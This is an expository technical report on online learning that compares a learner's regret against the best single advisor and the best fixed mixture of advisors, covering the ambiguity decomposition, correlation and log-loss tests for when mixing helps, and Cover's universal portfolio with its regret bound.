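# Competing with the best mixture of AI advisors rather than the best single advisor

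## What does it mean to compete with the best mixture of advisors?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning theory in which an algorithm makes predictions as data arrive. A learner faces a long series of questions. For each question, it hears from several advisors, uses their predictions to make its own, and then learns the outcome. An advisor can be any source of predictions, such as a weather model, a human forecaster or a language model. Researchers call advisors "experts", though the theory does not assume they have any expertise.

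A learner whose advisors are all bad will do badly too, so theorists judge it against a benchmark calculated afterwards from the same advisors, usually the best single advisor. An early paper, *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995), compares the expected number of mistakes an algorithm makes on a sequence of yes/no predictions with the number made by the best expert, without assuming anything about how the sequence was generated. A more demanding benchmark is the best fixed weighted average of all the advisors, which can do much better than any single advisor.

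### The protocol

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe the problem as a repeated game. With K advisors and T rounds, round t goes like this:

1. Each advisor k announces a prediction $p_{k,t}$. For a yes/no event this is a probability.
2. The learner chooses weights $w_{1,t},\dots,w_{K,t}$, none of them negative and all summing to one, and predicts the weighted average $\hat p_t=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,p_{k,t}$.
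3. The outcome $y_t$ becomes known.
4. The learner pays a loss $\ell(\hat p_t,y_t)$, and each advisor takes the loss $\ell(p_{k,t},y_t)$ for its own prediction.

The general version allows the learner to make any prediction, but averaging the advice is the natural strategy and the one that matters here. The weights in the average may depend on everything up to and including the current advice, but not on the outcome that follows.

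The set of allowed weight vectors is the simplex, written Δ. For two advisors it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one advisor, and every other point mixes two or more advisors. A mixture's prediction lies between the lowest and highest of the advisors' predictions, so if those are all too high or all too low, the mixture's prediction is too.

This report mainly uses two losses. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. If an event happens, the log loss is 0.105 nats for a forecast of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, 2.303 for 0.1, and infinite for zero. Squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, so for probabilities it never exceeds 1. Both losses are convex in the prediction, and both also have a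 stronger curvature property, exp-concavity, which makes especially small regret possible.

Regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of a comparator, a strategy chosen with hindsight. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the idea with a guessing game. Each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The comparator is the best constant guess, which is the average of all the adversary's numbers. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, however the adversary picks them. Over 1,000 rounds that is at most about 32, or 0.03 per round, and the per-round bound keeps shrinking as T grows. Orabona calls an algorithm no-regret when its average regret per round tends to zero or below against every fixed comparator. The player's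 total loss may still be large if the numbers are scattered, but the best constant guess will have a large loss too.

### Two comparators

The total loss of the best single advisor is

$$L_T^{\text{advisor}}=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(p_{k,t},\,y_t\big),$$

and the total loss of the best fixed mixture is

$$L_T^{\text{mixture}}=\min_{q\in\Delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,p_{k,t},\ y_t\Big).$$

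The weights q are the same in every round. Only the learner's own weights may move.

The best mixture never loses more than the best advisor. Suppose advisor 3 has the smallest total loss. Putting all the weight on advisor 3 is also a mixture, at a corner of the simplex, and it has the same total loss as advisor 3. The best mixture has the smallest total loss over the whole simplex, including that corner, so its loss can only be equal or lower. The lecture notes *Online Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhou, 2018) make this easy to see by writing the two regrets one above the other. The formulas match except that one takes the minimum over the whole simplex and the other only over its corners.

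A learner whose total loss is within some amount R of the best mixture's is therefore also within R of the best advisor's. But a learner that stays close to the best advisor can still fall behind the best mixture by an amount that grows with every round. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes competing with the best weights in hindsight as the general goal of work on linear mixtures. It also points out that this is the same problem as choosing a portfolio of stocks, with the probability an advisor gave to the actual outcome serving as a stock's return.

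The gap between the best single advisor and the best mixture depends on the data. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) measured both on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The advisors were raw weather models, statistically corrected versions of those models, and quantiles from a corrected ensemble forecast. When both were chosen with hindsight for each station and forecast horizon, the best single advisor had a root mean squared error of 1.37 °C and the best fixed mixture had 1.23 °C. The equal-weight average is also a fixed mixture, but its error was 1.41 °C, so although the best mixture always does at least as well as the best advisor, other mixtures can do worse.

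For exponentially weighted averaging, one of the simplest algorithms, Pfitzner and colleagues note that the known regret bound against mixtures is looser than the bound against single advisors. Even so, in their data, the error of their best algorithms fell to 1.24 °C when the algorithms were set to compete with mixtures.

### An example with two advisors

Suppose an event happens on every round. Advisor A gives it probability 0.9 on odd rounds and 0.1 on even rounds, and advisor B does the reverse. The table shows the loss from several ways of using them.

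| Rule | Log loss, odd rounds | Log loss, even rounds | Average log loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.204 | 0.41 |
| Follow B | 2.303 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.41 |
| Average A and B half and half | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin and follow A or B (expected loss) | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.41 |
| Follow A on odd rounds, B on even rounds | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.01 |

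Each advisor alternates between very good and very bad forecasts, and under log loss the bad rounds account for most of its total loss. The event happens every round, so the half-and-half mixture's constant forecast of 0.5 is uninformative, but its total loss is little more than half of either advisor's.

No fixed weights do better than equal ones. With weight q on A, the mixture assigns the event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8q on odd rounds and 0.9 − 0.8q on even ones. The log loss over a pair of rounds is minus the logarithm of the product of these two probabilities. They add to 1, so their product is largest, and the loss smallest, when they are equal, at q = 1/2.

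Over 100 rounds, the best advisor loses 120.4 nats and the best mixture loses 69.3. A learner that copies A in every round has zero regret against the best advisor, so by the usual standard it has nothing to improve. Its regret against the best mixture is 51.1 nats, and it grows by the same amount with every further 100 rounds.

### Averaging predictions and picking an advisor at random

A learner can use a set of weights to average the advisors' predictions, or it can treat the weights as probabilities, draw one advisor at random and follow only that advisor. These two uses are easy to confuse because both require nonnegative weights that sum to one. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2022) uses the same notation for both, with weights that are "possibly selection probabilities or contribution coefficients".

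Averaging the forecasts gives a loss of $\ell(\sum_k w_k p_k,\,y)$, the loss of the average. Drawing one advisor at random gives an expected loss of $\sum_k w_k\,\ell(p_k,y)$, the average of the losses. If the loss is convex, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, by Jensen's inequality. In the example, both methods give each advisor a weight of one half, but tossing a coin to choose an advisor gives a loss of 1.204 nats a round, the same as always following A, while averaging gives 0.693.

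The two comparators are also equivalent when the learner follows one advisor chosen at random. The expected loss is then linear in the weights, and a linear function on a simplex takes its minimum at a corner, so no mixture can have a lower expected loss than the best advisor. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) sets up the experts problem in this linear form, where competing with the whole simplex gains nothing over competing with its corners. A gain is possible only if the learner averages the predictions themselves and the loss is curved.

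Sometimes the options cannot be averaged, as when a driver must turn left or right at a fork, and the learner can only mix them by choosing at random. Li and colleagues show why it should randomise, using a game with two options and a loss of 1 for each wrong choice. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule can make it wrong in all T rounds. One of the two options is right in at least half of those rounds, so the learner's regret against always choosing it is at least T/2. If the learner chooses at random, the adversary cannot know its choice in advance.

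### Why the comparator stays fixed

Some comparators are stronger than the best fixed mixture. In the last row of the table, a rule that switches by parity loses only 0.105 nats a round, compared with 0.693 for the best fixed mixture. Orabona concedes that a single fixed competitor is no longer an obvious choice once the data can be arbitrary, but he keeps to it for most of his book because it is still interesting in many settings and simpler to explain. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* instead lets the competitor's weights change from round to round.

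However, the benchmark would be useless if the comparator could change freely every round. Suppose A always forecasts 0.9, B always forecasts 0.1, and a fair coin decides whether the event happens. A comparator that can switch with hindsight follows whichever advisor turned out to be closer and loses 0.105 nats a round. The best forecast of a fair coin is 0.5, so no learner can get its expected loss below 0.693 nats, and its expected regret grows by at least 0.588 nats a round. Guarantees against a moving comparator therefore have to depend on how much it moves.

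A fixed comparator was the wrong target during one episode in the French temperature data. For about ten days one mid-December, almost all the forecasts for Chamonix were too warm. Only two advisors, the 10% and 30% quantiles of the ensemble, stayed close to the observed temperature. Both had poor records overall, and the algorithms kept their weights near zero for the whole episode. Pfitzner and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithms being designed to compete with the best fixed advisor or mixture rather than the best sequence of advisors, and partly to the weights depending on losses accumulated over the whole past.

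Another way to handle a suspected pattern is to add an advisor that follows it. With the parity rule as a third advisor alongside A and B, the best fixed mixture has a loss of 0.105 nats per round.

### Unverified AI advisors

Someone who consults several AI models is often in the learner's position. The models disagree, and nobody has verified which are reliable on the question at hand. Regret guarantees suit this situation because they do not assume that any advisor is reliable. In Hazan's version of the problem, the advisors' losses may be arbitrary, "possibly even adversarial, trying to mislead the decision maker".

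*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) suggests why mixtures might matter. It studies a user who deals with several AI agents, each misaligned with the user in a different way. Its main condition is that the user's utility function lies approximately within the convex hull of the agents' utility functions, meaning that some weighted average of the agents' aims comes close to what the user wants, even if no single agent does. Under that condition, competition among the agents can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. The theorems concern strategic agents and an average of aims, so they do not carry over directly to pooled forecasts. In both settings, though, the target may lie inside the simplex of mixtures, far from the corners that represent single advisors.

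Regret guarantees need an outcome that becomes known and a loss that measures what the user cares about. For temperature forecasts, both are available within days. Much of the advice people seek from AI models may have neither, and then nobody can compute the loss of the best advisor or the best mixture.

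## When can a mixture beat every advisor in it?

The best fixed mixture always does at least as well as the best single advisor, but it doesn't always do better. Whether it does better depends on the shape of the loss and on how often the advisors make the same mistakes on the same rounds.

### When the loss is linear

Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, treats predicting as well as the best of several functions and predicting as well as their best convex combination as separate problems. The two problems are the same if the loss is linear in the weights, because no mixture can then beat the best single advisor. The loss is linear, for example, when the learner follows one advisor drawn at random.

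Averaging the predictions does not always get around this. Under absolute loss, the distance between prediction and outcome, a forecast p for a yes/no event loses 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. Both are straight lines in p, so the loss of an averaged forecast equals the average of the losses. In the earlier example, advisors A and B take turns forecasting 0.9 and 0.1. Each has an average absolute loss of 0.5, and so does every mixture of them. For a quantity such as temperature, absolute loss has a kink at the outcome, so averaging can help when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of it. If one forecast is two degrees too high and another two degrees too low, their average is right.

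### What averaging gains under a curved loss

Under a convex loss, averaging the advisors' predictions gives a loss no higher than the expected loss of picking one advisor at random with the same weights. The difference, called the Jensen gap, is the weighted average of the advisors' losses minus the loss of their weighted average prediction.

For squared loss the gap has a simple formula, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used to study groups of neural networks that had learned the same task. Write $\bar p=\sum_k w_k p_k$ for the mixture's prediction. Each advisor's squared error splits into three parts:

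$$(p_k-y)^2=(p_k-\bar p)^2+(\bar p-y)^2+2(p_k-\bar p)(\bar p-y).$$

Multiply this by $w_k$ and add up over the advisors. The last part cancels, because the weights sum to one and so $\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar p)=0$. Rearranging what is left gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$\underbrace{(\bar p-y)^2}_{\text{mixture's loss}}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-y)^2}_{\text{average loss}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{spread}}.$$

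In the example with A and B, the average loss is 0.41. Each forecast is 0.4 away from the half-and-half mixture's forecast of 0.5, so the spread is 0.16 and the mixture's loss is 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25.

The spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, does not depend on the outcome, so a learner can measure it before learning any outcomes. The mixture's loss cannot be negative, so the advisors' average loss must be at least as large as the spread. Advisors that disagree widely must therefore be badly wrong on average, but advisors that agree may all be wrong too.

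*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013), which gives the same proof, notes that this identity applies only to squared loss. Log loss is also convex, so averaging the forecasts still reduces loss relative to the advisors' average loss, but the size of the reduction (the Jensen gap) depends on the outcome. Suppose two advisors forecast 0.9 and 0.5, and the learner uses their average, 0.7. The Jensen gap is 0.043 nats if the event happens and 0.294 nats if it doesn't. Under squared loss, it is 0.04 in both cases.

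*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that log loss has an exact decomposition of the same form if the learner combines forecasts with a logarithmic pool, which is their normalised geometric mean, instead of the arithmetic mean. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is 0.75, and its loss is 0.112 nats below the average loss of the two forecasts whether or not the event happens.

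If the loss is not convex, pooling can do worse than the average advisor. Suppose three advisors answer yes/no questions, each is right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 35% of the time. Wood and colleagues account for this in their analysis of voting, where diversity can have a negative effect.

### Beating the average advisor and beating the best one

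The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that a mixture's squared loss is no larger than the weighted average of its members' losses. That is much weaker than beating the best of them. If an event happens after forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the two squared losses are 0.01 and 0.25, with an average of 0.13. The half-and-half mixture loses 0.09, which is better than the average but nine times the loss of the better advisor. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the decomposition, wrongly, as the reason why all ensembles work. (An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions someone pools.)

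A mixture beats the best advisor only if the advisors' disagreement makes up for the accuracy lost by including worse ones. If $L_k$ is advisor k's average loss per round and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest of these, the condition is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(L_k-L_{\text{best}})\ <\ \text{average spread}.$$

In the 0.9 and 0.5 case, the left side is 0.12 and the spread is only 0.04, so the mixture does not beat the better advisor. A and B are equally good over a pair of rounds, so the left side is zero and the mixture beats both if they disagree at all.

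When all advisors are equally good, the left side is zero for any weights, so the best weights are those that maximize the spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this in expectation for a family of losses that includes squared loss. It also shows that equal weights are best if the advisors meet a further symmetry condition, which two equally good advisors always meet.

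Disagreement alone doesn't make a mixture better, though. Wood and colleagues trained two ensembles of neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 hidden units per network and the other with 100. The smaller networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks predicted better because its members were so much more accurate.

### A test for squared loss

Suppose advisor i has the lowest loss and the learner is considering whether to give advisor j any weight. Let $e_i$ be advisor i's error on a round, meaning its prediction minus the outcome. If the learner moves a small weight ε from i to j, the mixture's error becomes $(1-\varepsilon)e_i+\varepsilon e_j$. With a bar for the average over rounds, its average squared loss is

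$$\overline{e_i^2}+2\varepsilon\big(\overline{e_ie_j}-\overline{e_i^2}\big)+\varepsilon^2\,\overline{(e_j-e_i)^2}.$$

For small ε the last term is negligible, so the loss falls exactly when

$$\overline{e_ie_j}<\overline{e_i^2}.$$

This test compares averages from the record and needs no assumption about where the errors came from. If no single advisor passes it against i, no mixture of any size beats i. When we move from i towards a mixture of several advisors, the initial rate of change in the loss is a weighted average of the rates for moving towards each advisor separately. If none of those rates is negative, the loss does not fall at first, and because it is convex in the weights, it cannot fall later.

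A similar condition identifies the best weights for a mixture of several advisors. Every advisor j with positive weight must satisfy $\overline{e\,e_j}=\overline{e^2}$, where e is the mixture's error. Krogh and Vedelsby give an equivalent condition, that each such advisor's loss minus its average squared distance from the mixture must equal the mixture's loss. They note that an advisor may be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight is zero. In a small experiment with ensembles of five networks that learned a square wave, weights chosen by this method gave clearly lower error than equal weights.

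If the errors average zero, the test becomes a condition on their correlation. Let $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviations of the two advisors' errors and ρ the correlation between them. Then $\overline{e_ie_j}=\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$ and $\overline{e_i^2}=\sigma_i^2$, so adding j helps when

$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}.$$

*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for two unbiased forecasts, and gives a formula for the best weights. An advisor as accurate as i helps unless its errors are perfectly correlated with i's. The less accurate an advisor is, the less correlated its errors must be with i's for it to help.

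For example, let $\sigma_i=1$ and $\sigma_j=2$, so advisor j's typical error is twice advisor i's. The correlation threshold is then 0.5, and the best weight on j is $(1-2\rho)/(5-4\rho)$ whenever that is positive. Advisor i alone has a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.

| Correlation ρ | Best weight on j | MSE of the best mixture | MSE of the half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
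| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.05 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, giving j a weight of 0.2 cuts the error by a fifth, but giving it a weight of 0.5 raises the error by a quarter. An advisor that passes the test should therefore get some weight, but possibly very little.

At a correlation of 0.8, the formula for the best weight gives −1/3 on j, which leaves 4/3 on i. If the learner could use these weights, the MSE would fall to 0.8. Advisor j's errors tend to be a magnified copy of i's, so subtracting some of j's forecast cancels part of i's error. A combination with negative weights is not a mixture in the sense used here, and Audibert treats competing with the best linear combination as a third problem.

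Economists have long used calculations like these. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with choosing weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. If the forecaster knows the variances and correlations of the individual errors, this variance cannot exceed that of the best single forecast. In practice forecasters have to estimate them, and equal weights are often hard to beat. Researchers have found this so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle.

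### A test for log loss

For log loss, let $p_i$ stand for the probability that advisor i gave to what actually happened. Moving a small weight ε from i to j changes the loss on that round to

$$-\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)p_i+\varepsilon p_j\big)=-\ln p_i-\ln\!\Big(1+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{p_j}{p_i}-1\Big)\Big)\approx-\ln p_i-\varepsilon\Big(\frac{p_j}{p_i}-1\Big).$$

The total loss therefore falls when the average of $p_j/p_i$ over the rounds exceeds 1. Geweke and Amisano (2009) use this condition in *Optimal Prediction Pools* to determine when the best pool of two models excludes one of them. Machete derives a two-part version for a forecaster who mixes a model with the long-run distribution of the quantity being forecast. A mixture beats both its members only if the averages of $p_j/p_i$ and $p_i/p_j$ both exceed 1.

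In the A and B example, the ratio of B's probability to A's is 1/9 on odd rounds and 9 on even rounds. This ratio and its inverse both average about 4.56, well above 1, so the best mixture gives weight to both advisors.

Because the test averages ratios, one very bad forecast can determine the result. Suppose one advisor gives the actual outcome probability 0.9 on each of 99 rounds and 0.001 on the hundredth, while a second advisor always forecasts 0.5. The first loses 17.3 nats in total and the second 69.3. But the average ratio of the second advisor's probability to the first's is 5.55, because the ratio on the hundredth round is 500. The best mixture gives the second advisor about 2% of the weight and loses 15.8 nats in total. Compared with the first advisor, the mixture loses slightly more on each of the first 99 rounds but much less on the last.

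Geweke and Amisano found something similar in financial data. They pooled six models that forecast the distribution of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and scored them with log loss on 7,324 trading days from December 1976 to December 2005. The optimal pools gave positive weight to models that were clearly inferior on their own, and the pools did substantially better than their best members. They chose these weights with hindsight, but they report that in the two-model pools, weights updated each day from past returns alone did almost as well.

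They also prove that a model with positive weight in a pool can drop to zero weight when other models are removed. So an advisor's value depends on which other advisors the learner has, and the learner can't tell which ones belong in the best mixture by ranking them on their individual losses.

### Why similar advisors add little

Each extra advisor might seem to average away a little more error, but correlation sets a limit. Suppose K advisors have unbiased errors, all with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is at least zero. The variance of the mixture's error is

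$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_k w_k^2+\rho\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\Big)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_k w_k^2\Big).$$

The two sides are equal because the weights sum to one, which makes the sum of all the cross-products $w_jw_k$ equal to $1-\sum_k w_k^2$. The sum of squared weights is smallest when all the weights are 1/K, so the best the learner can do is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big).$$

This never falls below ρσ², however many advisors the learner adds, because averaging reduces only the part of the errors that differs between advisors.

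With ten advisors and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.64σ². Ten advisors with independent errors would reduce it to 0.1σ², so the ten correlated advisors are only about as good as 1.6 independent ones. Most of the available gain comes from the first few advisors. Two already reduce the variance to 0.8σ², while going from ten to a hundred lowers it only to 0.604σ².

Adding an eleventh advisor that is equally accurate, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the others', would help far more. The best weights put about 0.39 on the new advisor and split the rest evenly among the original ten. This lowers the variance from 0.64σ² to 0.39σ², which is lower than any number of additional advisors like the first ten could bring it.

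*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models' forecasts. The study pooled five models' forecasts on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. It used a rescaled log score on which a constant 50% forecast earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were very similar, gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Bringing in a model fine-tuned for forecasting, whose forecasts were less similar, gained about 2.7 points.

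Grok 4 ranked only third of the five on its own, but removing it from the best five-forecast team worsened the team's score by about 1.7 points, more than removing any other member did. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened the score by less than 0.1 points.

These gains are small and come from a small test. Aitchison and colleagues chose the weights on the same questions they used for scoring, which inflates the mixtures' scores, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of contributions as more reliable than the exact sizes. Their similarity measure compares forecasts with each other, whereas the correlation in the formula is between errors. The decomposition by Wood and colleagues, which they cite as the explanation, does not strictly apply to their pools, because these are arithmetic averages scored with a log score. Jensen's inequality still implies that such a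 pool scores at least as well as its members do on average.

### When mixing cannot help

Mixing cannot remove a bias that all the advisors share. If every advisor's error is a common bias b plus its own noise, the mixture's error is also b plus some noise, because the weights sum to one. Averaging may reduce the noise, but the mean squared error cannot fall below b². If the advisors' noise terms are also nearly equal, the spread is close to zero and every mixture does about as badly as each advisor.

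A mixture can beat both advisors when their biases are in opposite directions. If one advisor is always 2 degrees too high and another always 1 degree too low, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 remove the error. The correlation condition doesn't cover this case because it assumes unbiased errors. The more general test does, because the product of the two errors is −2 on every round, below the better advisor's squared error of 1.

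A mixture's prediction also has to stay within the advisors' convex hull, which for a single number is the range from their lowest prediction to their highest. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 on every round and three advisors always forecast 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best mixture puts all its weight on the third advisor, since any other weights move the forecast further from 0.9.

A mixture can still beat every advisor overall when outcomes fall outside the hull. Yes/no outcomes are 0 or 1, and forecasts lie between them, so no mixture can do better on a given round than the advisor closest to the outcome. The half-and-half mixture of A and B still beats both advisors overall because the better forecaster keeps changing, and the mixture avoids the very large losses on each advisor's bad rounds.

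The right forecast can also lie outside the hull when no advisor has made a mistake. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and two advisors each have a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each correctly forecasts 0.8, so every mixture of them also forecasts 0.8. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who saw both would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1 (4 × 4) and forecast 0.94.

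*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that averaging calibrated forecasts generally produces this kind of excessive caution. A forecast is calibrated here if it equals the expected outcome given the forecaster's information. A weighted average of such forecasts varies less from case to case than the most variable one, unless all the weight is on forecasts identical to that one. A forecast that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as the most variable one. To get closer to that forecast, a pooling rule must be able to produce forecasts outside the hull.

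Mixing also fails when one advisor already has all the information the others could add. In the extreme case, advisor i's probabilities are the true ones. The expected ratio in the log-loss test is then

$$\sum_y p_i(y)\,\frac{p_j(y)}{p_i(y)}=\sum_y p_j(y)=1,$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. This is exactly the threshold, so giving weight to j gains nothing in the long run, and Geweke and Amisano prove that the best pool puts all its weight on i.

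The same thing happens when advisor i is imperfect and j's forecast is i's forecast plus random noise unrelated to i's error. The average of $e_ie_j$ then equals the average of $e_i^2$, so j is again exactly at the threshold. If the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their correlation is 0.5, which is where the best weight on j reaches zero in the table.

In a finite record, however, the averages fall slightly above or below the threshold by chance. The best mixture in hindsight will therefore often give some weight to an advisor that adds nothing, and the resulting small gain on past rounds will not continue on new ones.

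## How does Cover's universal portfolio keep pace with the best fixed mixture?

The best fixed mixture depends on outcomes the learner hasn't seen yet, so the learner needs a rule for choosing weights as it goes. The information theorist Thomas Cover published one in 1991 to solve an investment problem. His algorithm, the universal portfolio, has a total log loss at most (K − 1) ln(T + 1) nats above the best mixture's, whatever the advisors forecast and whatever happens.

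### Rebalancing between two assets

Suppose an investor can hold K assets. An asset's return for a day is its closing price divided by its opening price, so a return of 1.1 means a gain of 10%. A constant rebalanced portfolio keeps a fixed fraction of the investor's wealth in each asset. Price changes shift those fractions during the day, so the investor trades to restore them before the next day starts.

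Orabona uses a market with two assets to show why this can make money. The first asset's price never changes. The second's halves on odd days and doubles on even days, so it returns to its starting price every two days. An investor who buys and holds either asset, or some of each, makes nothing over an even number of days.

An investor who rebalances to half and half starts with 50 cents in each asset. On day 1 the second asset halves, which leaves 75 cents. The investor moves money into the fallen asset to hold 37.5 cents in each. On day 2 the second asset doubles, and the total is 37.5 + 75 = 112.5 cents. Wealth grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days, so one dollar becomes about 361 dollars after 100 days.

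The profit comes from buying after each fall and selling after each rise. If one asset outperformed the other every day, the best constant rebalanced portfolio would hold only that asset, and rebalancing would gain nothing. The calculation leaves out trading costs. *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs* (Blum and Kalai, 1997) adds them to the analysis as a fixed percentage of each trade. A learner that pools forecasts has no trading costs when it changes its weights.

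### From wealth to log loss

To turn the investment problem into a forecasting problem, replace assets with advisors. Let $x_{k,t}$ be the probability that advisor k gave in round t to what actually happened, and treat it as the return on advisor k. A learner who starts with wealth 1 and divides it according to the weights $w_{k,t}$ ends with

$$W_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{k,t}\,x_{k,t}.$$

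Each factor is the probability that the learner's mixture gave to the outcome of that round, so $-\ln W_T$ is the learner's total log loss. A constant rebalanced portfolio is a fixed mixture, and its final wealth gives its total log loss in the same way. Regret is then the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{regret}=\ln\frac{\text{wealth of the best fixed mixture}}{\text{wealth of the learner}}.$$

A regret of 4.6 nats means the best mixture ends with about 100 times the learner's wealth. That would be a terrible result for an investor over a few weeks, but over 1,000 forecasts the regret averages less than 0.005 nats per forecast.

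Probabilities never exceed 1, so a forecaster's "wealth" can never grow, but this doesn't affect the regret. Mhammedi and Rakhlin (2022), in *Damped Online Newton Step for Portfolio Selection*, point out that regret does not depend on the scale of the returns, because multiplying every return in a round by the same number changes the forecaster's wealth and the best fixed mixture's by the same factor. If we halve the returns on the even days in Orabona's market, we get two advisors who take turns giving the outcome probabilities of 1 and 0.5. Advisors A and B from the earlier example alternate in the same way, between 0.9 and 0.1.

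### The algorithm

One Bayesian approach treats the K advisors as K hypotheses. It starts with equal weights and multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability the advisor gave to each outcome. In investment terms, the learner divides its money equally among the advisors on the first day and never rebalances. Its final wealth is the average of the advisors' final wealths, which is at least 1/K of the best advisor's, so its regret against the best advisor is at most ln K. But A and B end with equal wealth after 100 rounds, so a learner that averages over them loses 120.4 nats, the same as either advisor.

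Cover's algorithm is also a Bayesian average, but its hypotheses are the mixtures. Every point q in the simplex is a constant rebalanced portfolio, with wealth $W_t(q)=\prod_{s\le t}\sum_k q_k x_{k,s}$ after t rounds. The learner chooses a prior distribution F over the simplex, such as the uniform distribution, and sets its weights to

$$w_t=\frac{\int_\Delta q\,W_{t-1}(q)\,dF(q)}{\int_\Delta W_{t-1}(q)\,dF(q)}.$$

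Cover's universal portfolio is the average of all mixtures, each weighted by its prior density times its wealth so far. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so the learner still needs only one weight per advisor in each round.

With A and B and a uniform prior, the learner starts with equal weights. In round 1, A gives the event a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, so mixtures with more weight on A become more probable and the learner's weight on A rises to 0.633. In round 2 the advisors swap forecasts, and the learner forecasts 0.393 and loses 0.93 nats. A learner who averaged over the advisors instead of the mixtures would have put 0.9 on A after round 1, forecast 0.18 and lost 1.71 nats. After round 2 the universal portfolio returns to equal weights. Over more rounds, the distribution over mixtures concentrates around the half-and-half mixture, and the weights change less and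 less.

The proof of the guarantee uses a simple identity for the learner's wealth. In round t it grows by the factor

$$\sum_k w_{k,t}x_{k,t}=\frac{\int_\Delta W_t(q)\,dF(q)}{\int_\Delta W_{t-1}(q)\,dF(q)}.$$

When we multiply these factors together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$W_T=\int_\Delta W_T(q)\,dF(q).$$

The learner's wealth is therefore the average wealth of all constant rebalanced portfolios. It is as if the learner had divided its starting money among infinitely many fund managers, each committed to one fixed mixture, and never moved money between them.

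### The volume argument

The learner does nearly as well as the best mixture even though it averages over all mixtures, including many bad ones. Blum and Kalai give a short argument for why this works. Mixtures close to the best one do almost as well, and they take up enough of the simplex to keep the average high.

Let q\* be the best mixture in hindsight. Choose a small number ε and consider every mixture of the form

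$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,q^*+\varepsilon v,$$

where v can be any point in the simplex. Returns are never negative, so in each round q earns at least (1 − ε) times what q\* earns, even if v earns nothing. After T rounds the wealth of q is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times that of q\*.

These mixtures form a copy of the simplex, shrunk by a factor of ε around q\*. The simplex has K − 1 dimensions, so the copy fills a fraction $\varepsilon^{K-1}$ of its volume. Under a uniform prior, the learner's wealth is at least this fraction multiplied by the lowest wealth inside the copy:

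$$W_T\ \ge\ \varepsilon^{K-1}(1-\varepsilon)^T\,W_T(q^*).$$

With ε = 1/(T + 1), the volume is $(T+1)^{-(K-1)}$, and the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is never below 1/e. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ (K-1)\ln(T+1)+1.$$

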